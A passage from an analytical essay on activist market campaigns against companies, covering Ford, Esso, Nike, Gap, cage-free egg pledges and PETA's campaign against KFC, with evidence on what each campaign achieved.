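Ford did make a concession in April 2008, but to different people, a coalition of religious and public investors. Ford set out plans to cut greenhouse gas emissions from its new vehicles by 30 per cent by 2020, and the coalition dropped a shareholder resolution in return, as Planet Ark's *Ford Wins Over Critics With Greenhouse Pledge* (2008) reports. The investors went ahead with a similar resolution at General Motors. Friends of the Earth, which had taken part in the campaign against Ford, argued in *Ford global warming announcement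 unimpressive* (2008) that Ford's targets did not appear to go beyond what new fuel economy law already required, and that investors deserved most of the credit. The group also observed that Ford had moved from the worst fuel economy of any major carmaker to the second worst, behind General Motors.

That improvement may be partly due to the campaign, or to rising petrol prices, which hurt sales of Ford's larger vehicles. A much larger change came in May 2009, when the Obama administration announced that it would raise the national fuel economy standard to match California's, which Ford had fought through lobbying and lawsuits, according to the Rainforest Action Network. Mulally said he was pleased. Ford had wanted a single national rule, though a weaker one, and a rule that applies to every carmaker costs each of them less than a promise made alone. When a demand is expensive mainly because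 rivals can ignore it, campaigners may gain more from a sympathetic chief executive's support for regulation than from a voluntary concession.

### The boycott of Esso

ExxonMobil trades in Europe as Esso. After President George W. Bush rejected the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty on cutting greenhouse gas emissions, Greenpeace, Friends of the Earth and the student group People & Planet launched the Stop Esso boycott in Britain on 8 May 2001. MORI's *Petrol Buyers Would Boycott Esso* lists their reasons for singling out the company. They said Esso was the financial power behind Bush, had done the most to undermine the treaty, refused to accept that its oil was warming the climate, and invested none of its profits in renewable energy. The boycott was to last until Esso supported the treaty.

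Esso was also the biggest company in its industry. New Statesman (2001) reported that ExxonMobil had made $17.7 billion the previous year, the largest profit of any company in the world, and that more than 70 per cent of people in Britain lived within two miles of an Esso station. So the boycott is not a pure case of targeting a laggard, just as the Home Depot campaign is not a pure case of targeting a market leader. Campaigners would probably not have boycotted a small oil company with the same views on the climate.

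Bad conduct relative to competitors did matter in the ExxonMobil boycott. *Boycotts target friends of Bush*, in The Christian Science Monitor, reported that the first calls for a consumer boycott, in April 2001, named Texaco, ExxonMobil and Chevron together. Kimberly Wilson of Greenpeace later explained that naming only one company helps because once people learn that it is worse than other petrol companies, they have no reason to keep buying from it. Campaigners could hardly have made the same complaints against BP and Shell, which had left the lobby group that opposed action on the climate and had renewable energy businesses. When the demand is that companies stop obstructing a policy, campaigners can only press the laggards, because the careful firms have already complied.

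According to MORI's *Drivers Decide On Petrol*, the share of petrol buyers who said they regularly bought from Esso fell from 26 per cent in August 2001 to 19 per cent in July 2002. Each survey covered fewer than 600 petrol buyers, so the true fall could have been anywhere from about 2 to 12 percentage points. The share who said they had already stopped buying from Esso because of its stance rose only from 2 to 5 per cent, which would account for less than half of the fall. Supermarkets' share of petrol buyers rose by four points over the same period, and their customers may have wanted cheaper petrol.

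The effect on public opinion is harder to find. In both surveys, 51 per cent of petrol buyers said that they had stopped buying from Esso or would stop if asked. In a poll for the campaign just before its launch, 53 per cent had said they would stop. A year of pickets and celebrity endorsements had turned a few willing people into boycotters but had not made more people willing. The question told respondents what environmental groups alleged against Esso, so it measured their reaction to the allegations, not whether they had already heard them. The polls therefore cannot show how much attention the campaign won, and it could have become well known without persuading anyone new.

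Investors changed their position more. A resolution asking ExxonMobil to set out its plans for renewable energy won 8.9 per cent of shareholders' votes in 2001 and 20.3 per cent in 2002, according to *Shareholders send message on climate to ExxonMobil* (2002). A similar resolution got 21 per cent in 2003, which still left the company with nearly four-fifths of the vote. Deutsche Bank warned clients in September 2002 that being known as the chief enemy of the environment was a risk for such a consumer brand. Campaigners took some of the credit for the votes, although shareholders were also hearing that neglecting renewables could damage the company's profits.

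ExxonMobil changed its communications strategy, and Greenpeace's *Esso* (2005) quotes an Esso vice president who told a trade newsletter in November 2002 that the boycott was undoubtedly one of the major factors. But in February 2005 Greenpeace was still asking people not to buy Esso petrol and demanding that the company accept the scientific consensus, support mandatory cuts in emissions and stop funding groups that cast doubt on climate science. ExxonMobil made a profit of $25 billion in 2004.

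Ford and ExxonMobil were nearly opposite targets. Ford was headed by an environmentalist and ExxonMobil disputed climate science, but neither gave campaigners what they asked for. Both faced demands that threatened the products they made most of their money from. Supporting a treaty costs an oil company nothing at first, but a treaty that worked would have meant selling less oil. Home Depot, Lowe's and Citigroup could meet the demands on them by changing suppliers or declining some loans. In these cases the size of the demand predicts the outcome better than the kind of target does, but the cases are few, and the campaigns that activists and journalists remember are not a fair sample. RAN might have got no further with General Motors in 2003 than it did with Ford, though it might have made more progress with Ford by asking for the 25 per cent that the company had already promised.

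## Sweatshop campaigns: Nike and Gap

Raising the pay of people who sew shoes costs a shoe company far less than giving up sport utility vehicles would have cost Ford. By Nike's own account, factory labour made up about 4 per cent of the cost of a $90 shoe in 1998 (Harrison and Scorse 2005, *Improving the Conditions of Workers?*). The anti-sweatshop campaigns of the 1990s therefore show what activists can get from a famous brand that can afford their demands.

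### Why activists chose Nike

Nike designs and advertises shoes, but contractors make them. Willamette Week's *Nike's Achilles' Heel* recounts how Jeff Ballinger, an American labour organiser working in Indonesia, took up the cause of workers who went on strike at some of these contractors. He studied conditions at Nike's suppliers with American government grants, and *Harper's* magazine published his article about them in 1992. Ballinger seems to have chosen Nike partly because he was already in Indonesia and had evidence about its suppliers.

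Campaigners who joined later gave more strategic reasons. The British campaign group No Sweat (2002) justified targeting Nike by citing years of reliable reports of abuse in its factories. It added that Nike was the market leader in sportswear, one of the industries with the worst records, and had led the move into low-wage countries. Other activists said that other manufacturers followed Nike's lead. None of these arguments depends on Nike's suppliers being worse than its rivals'.

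It is hard to establish whether Nike and Gap were among the worst offenders. Den Hond and colleagues cite researchers who say they were. Harrison and Scorse's pay figures for Indonesia are not broken down by brand, but in 1990 foreign-owned clothing, textile and shoe factories there paid unskilled workers about $756 a year, compared with $459 at domestic ones. Foreign-owned factories in other industries paid $1,517. A factory that sewed for Nike probably paid badly by multinational standards but fairly well for the local clothing trade.

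Campaigners used Nike's advertising against it. Global Exchange, a human rights group in San Francisco, organised a campaign in which more than a dozen women's groups and individual women asked Phil Knight, who ran Nike, to spend 10 per cent of its advertising budget on improving factory conditions. According to the Feminist Majority Foundation, its president, Eleanor Smeal, complained of a "disconnect" between Nike's advertisements about women's empowerment and its treatment of a workforce that was 80 to 90 per cent female. *Cicih Sukaesih's North America Nike Tour* records that Global Exchange and other groups also sponsored a speaking tour by Sukaesih, an Indonesian who had lost her job at a Nike supplier after organising a strike.

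Some campaigners wanted to damage Nike's reputation without reducing its sales. No Sweat did not call for a boycott because some Nike workers opposed one. Factory managers had told workers that they were losing their jobs because of consumer boycotts of Nike, and this could have turned the workers against the campaign.

### What Phil Knight promised

In May 1998 Knight admitted in a speech that Nike's products had become "synonymous with slave wages, forced overtime and arbitrary abuse". He promised to raise the minimum age to 18 in shoe factories and 16 in clothing factories, apply American standards for indoor air, involve outside organisations in monitoring, and provide more education and small loans. He also defended the company, saying in the text carried by Stanford University's *The Nike Controversy* that its factories were far better than the Japanese ones that had made its shoes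 26 years earlier.

Three years later, Global Exchange argued in an assessment reposted by the blog For News Only that Knight had turned the media's attention to problems Nike was willing to address. He had promised nothing on subsistence wages, forced overtime or workers' freedom to organise. The group accused Nike of inaction and demanded independent monitoring with the results published in full.

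"Inaction" did not describe Nike's whole record. Nike made the new age limits company policy. It also had 85 people working full-time on labour and environmental standards, according to Harrison and Scorse, and inspected factories daily or weekly. But Nike's own staff did this work, and critics wanted inspectors independent of Nike.

Pay was the most serious omission. Nike said it had greatly increased wages in Indonesia, but Ballinger replied that the increases had not kept up with inflation. AlterNet's *Sweaty Sneakers* (2000) reported a campaigner's estimate that workers' daily pay had fallen from $2.46 to about $1 because the Indonesian currency had collapsed. Nike did not cause the collapse, but it was paying less in dollars for the same labour even after the increases, so it had plenty of room to pay more.

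Campaigners disagreed about whether to negotiate with Nike. In a 2007 interview with Corporate Crime Reporter, *Ballinger Says CSR Is a Fraud That Undermines Worker Rights*, Ballinger said that Medea Benjamin of Global Exchange had let slip in about 1997 that she was talking to the company. He thought nobody should talk to Nike until it had agreed to make its contractors rehire workers they had fired, and that the talks had helped to weaken the movement. Bullert (2000), who studied the campaign's public relations, reports that Global Exchange wanted to declare victory and move on to Gap, and that funders were wary of campaigns against a single company. Moving on makes sense if the aim is to change an industry and the first company's promises are good enough to serve as an example to its rivals, but fired workers lose their leverage when the campaign leaves.

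### Gap and the Mandarin factory

Gap had already faced a campaign over Mandarin International, a Taiwanese-owned factory in El Salvador. In 1995 workers there organised and went on strike, and the owners fired hundreds of them. A 2001 press report archived by Global Policy Forum describes guards dragging women out by the hair. The National Labor Committee, a union-backed group in New York, took up the case. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *One Man's Fight Against Sweatshops*, the group had four staff and a budget of about $250,000. That was a quarter of what the Rainforest Action Network expected to spend on one campaign in a year.

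Mandarin had also sewn for J.C. Penney, Liz Claiborne and Casual Corner, so the abuses at its factory could not have determined which company the committee targeted.

Gap had a code of conduct that required its suppliers to obey local labour law, and campaigners used it against the company. Judith Viera, a teenager who had sewn Gap T-shirts at Mandarin, told the journalist David Bacon that nobody had ever mentioned a code to the workers. Barbara Briggs and Charles Kernaghan of the committee gathered her testimony in *The GAP and the Sweatshop Labor in El Salvador*, which calls such codes "much-touted" but adds that a number of other American clothing companies had them. The code therefore helps explain how the committee attacked Gap, but it is weak evidence of why the committee chose the company. It is hard to find a statement in which the campaigners gave the code or Gap's progressive image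 as their reason.

Gap's shops are at least as likely an explanation. The company sold its own brand in shops that carried its name, so protesters could stand outside them. *United States: Campaign Against 'Sweatshop' Products* (Bauduy, 1995) describes hundreds of people chanting "Shame on the GAP!" outside its store in Herald Square, New York. One of the two young workers who spoke there, Lesly Rodriguez, had made sweaters for Liz Claiborne in Honduras, so the protest was using Gap to represent the industry.

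Gap at first denied the abuses, then signed an agreement with the committee on 15 December 1995. According to Multinational Monitor (1996), it was the first big multinational retailer to accept independent monitoring of its contractors. Human rights groups and El Salvador's human rights ombudsman gained access to the factory. Gap stopped ordering from Mandarin and agreed to resume only once certain conditions were met. From March 1996, a new Salvadoran monitoring group checked whether the factory followed the agreement, the law and Gap's code, as New Tactics' *Independent Monitoring to Verify and Oversee Effective Compliance with Codes of Conduct* explains.

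According to the press report in Global Policy Forum's archive, six years after the strike the factory was cleaner, its bathrooms were unlocked, and workers had coffee breaks and a board of monitors to whom they could complain. One worker's pay had risen only from 55 to 60 cents an hour. The agreement ended much of the abuse but did little for wages, and Gap's code had called only for suppliers to obey the law.

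The agreement also failed to attract Mandarin's other customers. J.C. Penney, Liz Claiborne and Casual Corner placed no orders during a later year of monitoring, according to an article in the legal database vLex. "No American company is anxious to make this succeed," Kernaghan said. The companies may have had ordinary commercial reasons, but a buyer who wanted to avoid outside inspectors could use another factory. The Los Angeles Times' *Labor Dept. Adds Gap Inc. to 'Good Guy' Retailer List* reports that the U.S. Labor Department put Gap on a public list of "good guy" retailers after the agreement, to encourage others to join.

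The agreement did not protect Gap from further campaigns either. In 2002 the clothing workers' union UNITE ran a consumer campaign over factories that supplied Gap and other retailers, featuring a Salvadoran factory that its owners had closed after labour disputes. UNITE and Gap later announced that they would both support workers who had lost their jobs and were trying to open a fully unionised export factory in El Salvador. Gap had again shown that it would work with activists, which is one reason they might keep targeting it.

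### What happened to wages in Indonesia

A company's promise or improvements at one factory cannot show whether a campaign raised pay across a country. The economists Harrison and Scorse tested this with a compulsory government survey that covered almost every Indonesian manufacturer with more than 20 employees. They used data only up to 1996 because the financial crisis of the following year would have hidden any effect of the campaigns.

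Harrison and Scorse compared changes in two groups of factories over the same period, so that anything affecting both groups alike cancels out. *Moving Up or Moving Out?* (2004), the first version, compared foreign-owned and exporting factories in textiles, clothing and shoes, the industries activists had targeted, with foreign-owned and exporting factories in other industries. The 2005 version also identified the districts where campaigners had concentrated on suppliers of Nike, Reebok, Adidas and similar brands, and compared clothing and shoe factories there with similar ones in other districts. The table gives the 2005 averages for unskilled workers, in 1996 dollars, with the percentage rises calculated from them.

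| Factories | Annual pay, 1990 | Annual pay, 1996 | Rise in pay | Unskilled workers per factory, 1990 | Unskilled workers per factory, 1996 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textiles, clothing and shoes: foreign-owned | $756 | $967 | 28% | 738 | 1,127 |
| Textiles, clothing and shoes: exporting | $623 | $886 | 42% | 404 | 766 |
| Textiles, clothing and shoes: domestic | $459 | $613 | 34% | 95 | 90 |
| Other industries: foreign-owned | $1,517 | $1,618 | 7% | 289 | 354 |
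| Other industries: exporting | $824 | $905 | 10% | 400 | 297 |
| Other industries: domestic | $483 | $661 | 37% | 62 | 62 |

Pay at domestic factories rose quickly without help from activists, because the government more than doubled the real minimum wage under American pressure. But foreign-owned and exporting clothing and shoe factories raised pay much faster than their counterparts in other industries, and that difference still needs explaining. Pay rose by $182 more at exporters and $110 more at foreign-owned factories, though the $110 gap was not statistically significant before Harrison and Scorse controlled for other differences between factories.

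Between 1990 and 1996, real wages rose 20 to 25 per cent more in foreign-owned and exporting clothing and shoe factories in districts where activists had concentrated their efforts than in similar factories in other districts. Skilled workers' pay did not rise faster in the targeted factories. Harrison and Scorse took this as evidence that the gains did not come simply from a boom in clothing and shoes, which should have raised skilled workers' pay too.

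The 2004 version suggests that the campaigns raised pay by helping to enforce the government's minimum wage, at least where a foreign brand had something to lose. When Harrison and Scorse accounted for differences in how closely factories obeyed the minimum wage law, closer compliance explained all the extra wage growth at clothing and shoe exporters.

The final version, *Multinationals and Anti-Sweatshop Activism* (Harrison and Scorse 2010), again finds large real wage gains and no significant effect on employment. Profits and investment fell, and smaller factories became more likely to close. In the earlier versions, the higher minimum wage reduced unskilled employment across manufacturing by as much as 10 percentage points, but the campaigns did not reduce it further. Growth at the surviving clothing and shoe factories made up for closures.

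The finding on closures is less settled than the one on wages. In 2004 the extra closures were among exporters with at least 100 workers, whose chance of closing in a given year was about 2 percentage points higher. Harrison and Scorse found no link between closing and paying higher wages, and some of these factories might have moved abroad anyway. The wage gains are also somewhat overstated, since factories that later closed had responded less to the campaigns.

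The campaign did not obviously hurt Nike, whose share of the world footwear market rose by almost half during the 1990s. Its contractors were therefore raising pay while orders were growing. A campaign against a shrinking company might have led to more job losses.

### Adidas and Reebok

Activists hoped that pressing Nike would change its rivals, but Harrison and Scorse's study cannot test this because it counts suppliers of Nike, Reebok and Adidas together as targets. Wages in the targeted districts could have risen because Nike's suppliers changed and others copied them, or because campaigners also pressed Reebok and Adidas directly.

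The three companies also shared some factories. Oxfam Australia (2011) describes one in Bangkok that sewed for Nike, Reebok, Adidas and Levi's until it closed in 2002. When brands share a factory, improvements that one demands can benefit workers making the others' goods, so rivals may appear to have changed without changing how they treat suppliers.

Reebok responded to direct pressure in at least one case. Students campaigned over abuse at Kukdong, a Mexican factory that made university sportswear, and forced both Nike and Reebok to accept responsibility, according to The American Prospect (2001). The Adidas case gives less support to the idea that companies learn from campaigns against their rivals. *The Rise (and Fall?) of Adidas* (Kumar, 2012) argues that the company built a global brand while avoiding public scrutiny of its factories, until activists in several countries began a campaign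 against it. If so, activists still had to press Adidas separately after twenty years of pressure on Nike. However, Kumar was supporting the Adidas campaign and had reason to stress how little the company had changed.

### Whether the gains lasted

Harrison and Scorse warned that the wage gains might be temporary, since Nike was already moving production to cheaper countries such as Vietnam and Cambodia. Indonesia's currency collapsed the year after their data end. In 2008, according to Oxfam Australia, sportswear workers around Jakarta earned about 960,000 rupiah (then worth 112 Australian dollars) a month before overtime. Some had paid middlemen more than two months' wages to get their jobs.

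The campaigns also failed to raise pay or safety across the industry for good. The Worker Rights Consortium, an American group that monitors factories, calculated that garment workers' real wages fell in most of the producing countries it studied between 2001 and 2011. In 2013, after two decades of company codes and inspections, the Rana Plaza factory building in Bangladesh collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people. The Indonesian gains may have lasted, but nobody seems to have followed the same factories long enough to tell.

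Codes have also proved a weak tool at Nike. Richard Locke of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and two colleagues analysed Nike's audits of more than 800 suppliers and concluded in 2007 that monitoring alone had produced only limited results. Nike now tells a more positive story, and told ProPublica that it appreciated the efforts of former critics such as Cicih Sukaesih in "helping push the industry forward". But this is Nike's own account of its improvement, and what it pays would be better evidence.

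### Producers without a brand

The worst employers may have no brand to attack, so choosing targets by their brands can miss them. Bartley and Child's contrast between Liz Claiborne and Tultex is one example, and the Indonesian figures are another. Domestic clothing and shoe factories paid the least in both years, and their pay rose by $154, less than the $178 at domestic factories in other industries. The campaigns seem to have done nothing for workers at these factories. Harrison and Scorse doubted that similar campaigns would work as well in industries with thin profits and no recognisable brands.

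No Sweat answered the objection by arguing that pressing Nike made sense because a market leader shapes its industry, and it also urged supporters to lobby governments. The market-leader argument applies to contractors who compete for a big brand's orders, but not to a workshop that sells only in its local market.

Students focused on universities instead. The American Prospect pointed out that universities bought only about 2 per cent of clothing but, unlike ordinary shoppers, were organised buyers with the power to insist on standards. It expected the results to matter well beyond campus, and universities' later treatment of Russell Athletic gave that expectation some support. Other groups targeted more companies. Make Trade Fair's *Respect Workers' Rights in the Sportswear Industry*, written for the 2004 Athens Olympics, named seven less famous brands (Puma, Fila, ASICS, Mizuno, Lotto,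 Kappa and Umbro) alongside the three usual targets.

The Indonesian minimum wage also applied to factories without brands, but in 1995 fewer than 40 per cent of domestic manufacturers paid it on average, compared with 70 per cent of foreign-owned ones. Brand campaigns could embarrass Nike's suppliers into obeying a law that their neighbours ignored. Only better government enforcement would have made much difference at the neighbouring factories, and some of their workers might have lost their jobs as a result.

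## Cage-free egg campaigns and the order in which companies were pressed

Few shoppers could name an egg farm, so American activists who wanted hens out of cages ran market campaigns against the caterers, restaurants and grocers that buy eggs, expecting farmers to change when their customers did. They asked each company to announce a date by which it would buy only cage-free eggs. The usual battery cage gives each hen less room than a sheet of paper. Cage-free hens may still spend their lives in a crowded barn, so the demand was modest compared with what many of the activists wanted.

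### A demand companies could afford

*How the Humane Society convinced nearly 100 food companies* (Shanker, 2015) reports that the Humane Society of the United States cited a study that put the extra cost of cage-free eggs at about a penny an egg. Aramark, a catering company that had just promised to switch, called the premium "hefty" but would not give a figure. Faunalytics' *Tactics In Practice*, a review of the evidence for animal advocates, reports that American producers say cage-free housing costs at least 8 to 19 per cent more than cages.

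*Corporate Campaigns*, a study of how much activists should ask for, cites an estimate of $6 billion for converting the whole American egg industry to cage-free production. It compares this with the $7.5 billion to $37.5 billion that food retailers might lose if bad publicity cut their value by 1 to 5 per cent. The comparison overstates the campaigners' leverage, because those percentages come from scandals big enough for researchers to notice, and no campaign hits every retailer at once. Still, eggs are a small part of what most of these companies buy.

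The promise was also easy to understand and verify. A company either uses eggs from caged hens or it doesn't, and activists can check with its suppliers or ask for an outside audit. Most of the big animal groups agreed to campaign on this one issue, after years in which companies had received several different requests at once.

The same groups have had much less success with the Better Chicken Commitment, a demand they introduced in 2016 for chickens raised for meat. Its five requirements include more space, slower-growing breeds and independent checks. Meeting them raises production costs by 6 to 22 per cent, close to the range for cage-free eggs. Yet by February 2026, Faunalytics reports, companies had kept only 6 per cent of the chicken promises due by the end of 2025, compared with 64 per cent of the cage-free ones. Of the companies with chicken promises due by then, 76 per cent had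 published no progress. The chicken campaign started later, and chicken matters more to a restaurant's costs than eggs do. A promise with five parts also gives a company more to put off.

### From willing caterers to Walmart

Advocates pressed catering companies first, then fast-food chains, food manufacturers and finally grocers, according to Bollard's *Why Are US Corporate Cage-Free Campaigns Succeeding* (2017). Bollard worked for the Open Philanthropy Project, which gave the four main advocacy groups $3 million for these campaigns, so he was well informed but had an interest in their success.

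Before that sequence began, activists had won the easiest promises. Between 2005 and 2011 they got full cage-free pledges from companies with a reputation for social responsibility, such as Whole Foods and Unilever. Burger King and the pancake chain IHOP promised to buy 2 to 5 per cent of their eggs cage-free. These pledges helped few hens directly, but egg producers had to build some cage-free barns to meet them, and Bollard thinks this made it easier to expand later. If so, the early pledges made it cheaper for unwilling companies to concede, a benefit that Baron and Diermeier's model leaves out.

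The catering companies were a natural next step because students had spent a decade pressing universities to drop caged eggs, and companies like Aramark ran the canteens. By early 2015 the three largest, Aramark, Sodexo and Compass, had agreed to switch more than a billion eggs between them to cage-free. Aramark alone expected to buy 230 million eggs that year. Besides being the largest in their sector, these companies were used to agreeing to animal welfare requests. Sodexo, for example, had promised in 2012 to phase out gestation crates and then to buy only cage-free whole eggs, and in 2015 it extended the egg promise to liquid eggs.

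In September 2015 McDonald's, the leader in fast food, promised to buy only cage-free eggs in the United States and Canada within ten years. Activists had reasons to think it would concede. It had agreed to give up gestation crates in 2012, and it had just put the head of its British business, Steve Easterbrook, whom British advocates had contacted, in charge of the whole company. *Five Things You Didn't Know About McDonald's and Cage-Free Eggs* (Kowitt 2016) adds that Easterbrook wanted to revive sales by appealing to customers' new ideas about health. Still, the company's agreement was not certain, because six months earlier a research coalition it supported had published a report that was fairly favourable to larger "enriched" cages.

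Kowitt counted nearly 200 companies that had followed McDonald's by August 2016, with Taco Bell and Wendy's among the earlier ones. An advocate told Fortune (2016) that nothing moved a company more than hearing that its competitors had already agreed. But McDonald's example doesn't explain all of these decisions, since a California law against selling eggs from cramped hens had taken effect in January 2015 and undercover films of egg farms had been shown on national television.

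Supermarkets were the slowest to agree. In January 2016 the Boston broadcaster WGBH (2016) described a "domino effect" in the food industry that had not reached most supermarkets. Grants from Open Philanthropy at about that time allowed the groups to run bigger campaigns and more of them at once. Within a few months Kroger, Albertsons and Walmart had all given in. The Humane League, which had approached Walmart at the start of the year, said the company's promise covered 35 million hens.

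The groups pressed sectors roughly in order of how ready they were to change, and within each sector they looked for a leader that its rivals could not ignore. Nobody can know whether starting with Walmart in 2005 would have worked as well. The groups could hardly have tried, since Mercy for Animals then had two staff and The Humane League did not exist.

### How a campaign ran

The Humane Society's Josh Balk usually began with what he called a "polite email" to the chief executive, who would refer him to the right person. He brought statistics, photographs and videos to meetings and tried not to blame anyone. Advocates also held multi-day sessions with companies' food buyers to work out how to switch to cage-free eggs.

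If a company refused, the groups tried to meet with it again to describe the campaign they were about to launch. Bollard reports that many companies agreed once they had seen the plan. In Baron and Diermeier's model, this kind of victory takes the fewest resources because the activists never have to carry out the threat.

If the warning failed, the campaign went public. The Humane League's online petitions sent the company a message each time someone signed, and supporters filled its Facebook page with comments. Activists protested outside shops and bought advertisements near the company's headquarters. In the hardest cases, they recruited celebrities, including Brad Pitt and Ryan Gosling, to write letters. The Humane Society had bought shares in almost every large listed food company, so it could file shareholder resolutions even when managers would not talk to it.

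When a company conceded, the groups praised it publicly, often in the magazines its competitors read, and then moved on to a competitor. They thanked companies even for small steps. In January 2011 the Humane Society attended a shareholder meeting of the drive-in chain Sonic to thank it for aiming to buy 5 per cent of its eggs cage-free. Some campaigners later used the same approach in the AI industry.

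In 2014 The Humane League told Animal Charity Evaluators that it had won a commitment from every company it had targeted publicly, and that each campaign took a few months at most. That record suggests that it chose targets and demands it expected to win. The group Compassion Over Killing spent four years publicly asking Dunkin' Donuts to offer dairy-free milk in all its shops before the chain agreed to stock almond milk. In 2017 an international alliance led by The Humane League ran its first global campaign, against General Mills, which agreed within two weeks to go cage-free, according to The Humane League.

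### What the promises delivered

By April 2017 more than 200 American companies had made cage-free pledges, including the 25 largest grocers and 16 of the 20 largest fast-food chains. The U.S. Department of Agriculture estimated that these pledges would affect about 225 million hens, or about 70 per cent of the country's non-organic flock. Earlier pledges had covered less than 5 per cent.

Companies have kept many of these promises, but late. More than 1,000 pledges worldwide fell due in 2025. Faunalytics reports that companies had kept 64 per cent of the pledges due by then, but this figure includes earlier years. Companies had kept over 90 per cent of the pledges due by 2024, so the rate for those due in 2025 itself must be lower than 64 per cent. But a pledge counts as kept only when the company announces that all its eggs are cage-free, so a company that has switched nine-tenths of them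 counts as having failed.

About 6 per cent of hens in the United States lived outside cages in 2015. USDA (2026) estimated that 148.8 million did at the start of July 2026, about 48 per cent of the 312 million table-egg hens reported in USDA's *Chickens and Eggs* (2026). Organic hens, which have to be cage-free anyway, account for 22 million of the 148.8 million. The other 127 million are a little over half of the 225 million that the pledges were supposed to reach.

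The cage-free share rose fastest between June 2024 and June 2025, from 38.5 to 45.7 per cent, according to The Humane League's *The Tipping Point* (2025). Part of that rise came from a fall in the number of caged hens, to 155 million, while bird flu was killing millions of birds. By July 2026 the number in cages had risen to about 163 million. The cage-free flock grew by 18 million in the same period, so its share still rose, but more slowly.

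In 2019 the researcher Saulius Šimčikas estimated that corporate campaigns for hens and meat chickens had affected between 12 and 160 years of chicken life per dollar spent, in the version that The Humane League now quotes. He expected companies to carry out the promised change for 48 to 84 per cent of the hens their pledges covered, which looks reasonable so far given these results. Šimčikas has since said that a more detailed, unpublished estimate gave 65 years per dollar for 2019 and 2020, and about two and a half times as much for the earlier campaigns of 2016 to 2018.

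The Humane League estimates that its cage-free work from 2015 to 2024 affected about two hens per dollar. This looks far lower than Šimčikas's estimate because it counts each hen once, however long the change lasts. If the barns stay cage-free for ten years, two hens per dollar becomes 20 hen-years per dollar, which is within his range. But The Humane League has decided not to publish its data, so outsiders can't check the figure.

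### How much the law explains

Ten American states now ban battery cages, restrict the sale of eggs from caged hens, or do both. Humane World for Animals, formerly the Humane Society of the United States, reports in *Target renews, strengthens plan to sell only eggs from cage-free hens* that more than 600 of Target's 2,000 stores sell only cage-free eggs, largely because of such laws. Šimčikas estimated in 2019 that 18 to 26 per cent of American eggs would have been cage-free without corporate campaigns. He allowed for laws in only four states, so the same calculation would give a higher figure today. Legislation and pre-existing demand may therefore account for a large part of the 48 per cent, perhaps more than half.

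*The Impact of Corporate Social Responsibility on Animal Welfare Standards* tries to separate the two causes. Researchers at Rethink Priorities followed 44 countries over 13 years, allowing for legislation and bird flu. They found that each additional corporate pledge in a country raised the share of hens outside cages by an average of 0.035 percentage points, with a 95 per cent range of 0.01 to 0.06. An extra year under a cage-free law had about the same effect. Companies may find it easier to make pledges where farmers are already changing, so the researchers also used the timing of pressure campaigns to test whether changes in farming were leading to pledges.

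At that rate, 200 pledges would raise a country's cage-free share by 7 points, a small fraction of the American increase of about 42 points. But the average counts a single hotel's pledge the same as Walmart's, and the American pledges included many of the largest buyers in the country. The study is better evidence that pledges have an effect than of how much they achieved in the United States.

Campaigners disagree about what would have happened without the campaigns. The Humane League says hens would have had almost no chance of leaving their cages. Bollard is sure that advocates' work produced the pledges, but thinks much or all of the later success may have been inevitable after the early pledges. A 2018 study by the charity adviser Founders Pledge, summarised by Faunalytics, found that companies often made pledges right after campaigns, sometimes in joint announcements with activists,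 and that pledges dried up when campaigns paused. This is good evidence that campaigns produced pledges. Laws may have done more to make companies keep them, though activists also campaigned for those laws.

### Companies that missed their deadlines

Humane World for Animals' *100% of McDonald's eggs in the US now come from cage-free hens* reports that McDonald's reached its American goal ahead of the 2025 deadline. Several supermarket chains, the last big companies to promise, fell well short. They had given in under the heaviest pressure, which might have made their promises less sincere, but their promises were also harder to keep. McDonald's customers never see the price of the egg in a breakfast sandwich, while supermarket customers compare cartons. In one American study that Faunalytics cites, 55 per cent of consumers would pay nothing extra for cage-free eggs. A grocer that stops selling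 the cheaper ones risks losing those customers to a competitor, unless a state law binds the competitor too.

Activists responded to missed deadlines by campaigning again. They delivered 195,000 signatures to Target's headquarters, approached thousands of its staff at a company retreat and hired mobile billboards. Target then renewed its lapsed promise, with a new deadline of 2030 and yearly goals until then. Ahold Delhaize, which owns Food Lion and Stop & Shop, strengthened its cage-free plan after a similar campaign.

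The Humane League's *The 2026 Eggsposé* (2026) announces separate reports on caterers, food brands and restaurants, each naming companies that are behind. Some of these companies have deleted their cage-free policies. Truthout describes an earlier round of pressure on companies that would not say whether they had made any progress.

The most willing companies have already made progress, so activists increasingly have to press the laggards. The Humane League warns that helping each additional hen could cost more as a result, though it thinks work in other parts of the world might offset this. Activists can now hold a company to a promise it made itself, an advantage they lacked in 2015.

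### PETA and KFC

By 2001, People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals (PETA) had won welfare concessions from McDonald's, Burger King and Wendy's. KFC refused PETA's demands, and in January 2003, after long talks had failed, PETA launched a campaign called "Kentucky Fried Cruelty". It wanted KFC to make its suppliers give chickens more room, stop breeding them to grow so fast and kill them with gas instead of hanging them up conscious. The actress Pamela Anderson supported the campaign, and in 2004 PETA released undercover footage of workers kicking and stamping on chickens at one of KFC's suppliers in West Virginia.

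KFC's American business did not accept the programme. PETA's main success came in Canada in 2008, when the company that ran most of the KFC restaurants there agreed to buy from suppliers that used gas to kill chickens, and PETA ended its Canadian campaign. As a franchisee, that company could decide for itself. This suggests that activists facing a company that refuses should look for a division or partner that can agree on its own.

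PETA's campaign against KFC does not prove that large companies are bad targets, because its demand was so different from the one over eggs. KFC's business is chicken, and its parent company, Yum Brands, resisted PETA's expensive demand for years. Yet Taco Bell, which Yum also owns, agreed to the cheaper demand to go cage-free within months of McDonald's. PETA's persistence may have made other chains settle sooner, and the Rainforest Action Network's long fight with Mitsubishi may have had a similar effect, but nobody has measured this.

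### Why Direct Action Everywhere chose the humane brands

Direct Action Everywhere picketed companies that other animal groups regarded as the best in their industries. In March 2013 a few of its activists unfurled a banner at two Chipotle restaurants in Oakland and Berkeley, attacking the chain's claim to sell responsibly raised meat. By December the protests had spread to 16 cities, according to Salon (2014). The group also targeted Whole Foods, which by then sold only cage-free eggs.

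The group opposes any killing of animals for food, so its aim was to end the public's belief that meat could be humane, not to improve welfare standards. The companies that profited most from that belief were the obvious targets. The group's founder, Wayne Hsiung, and a fellow activist told The Daily Beast that the most destructive thing about Whole Foods was its wish to treat animals ethically. Like the anti-sweatshop activists who found hypocrites more interesting than ordinary wrongdoers, they also accused both companies of misleading customers.

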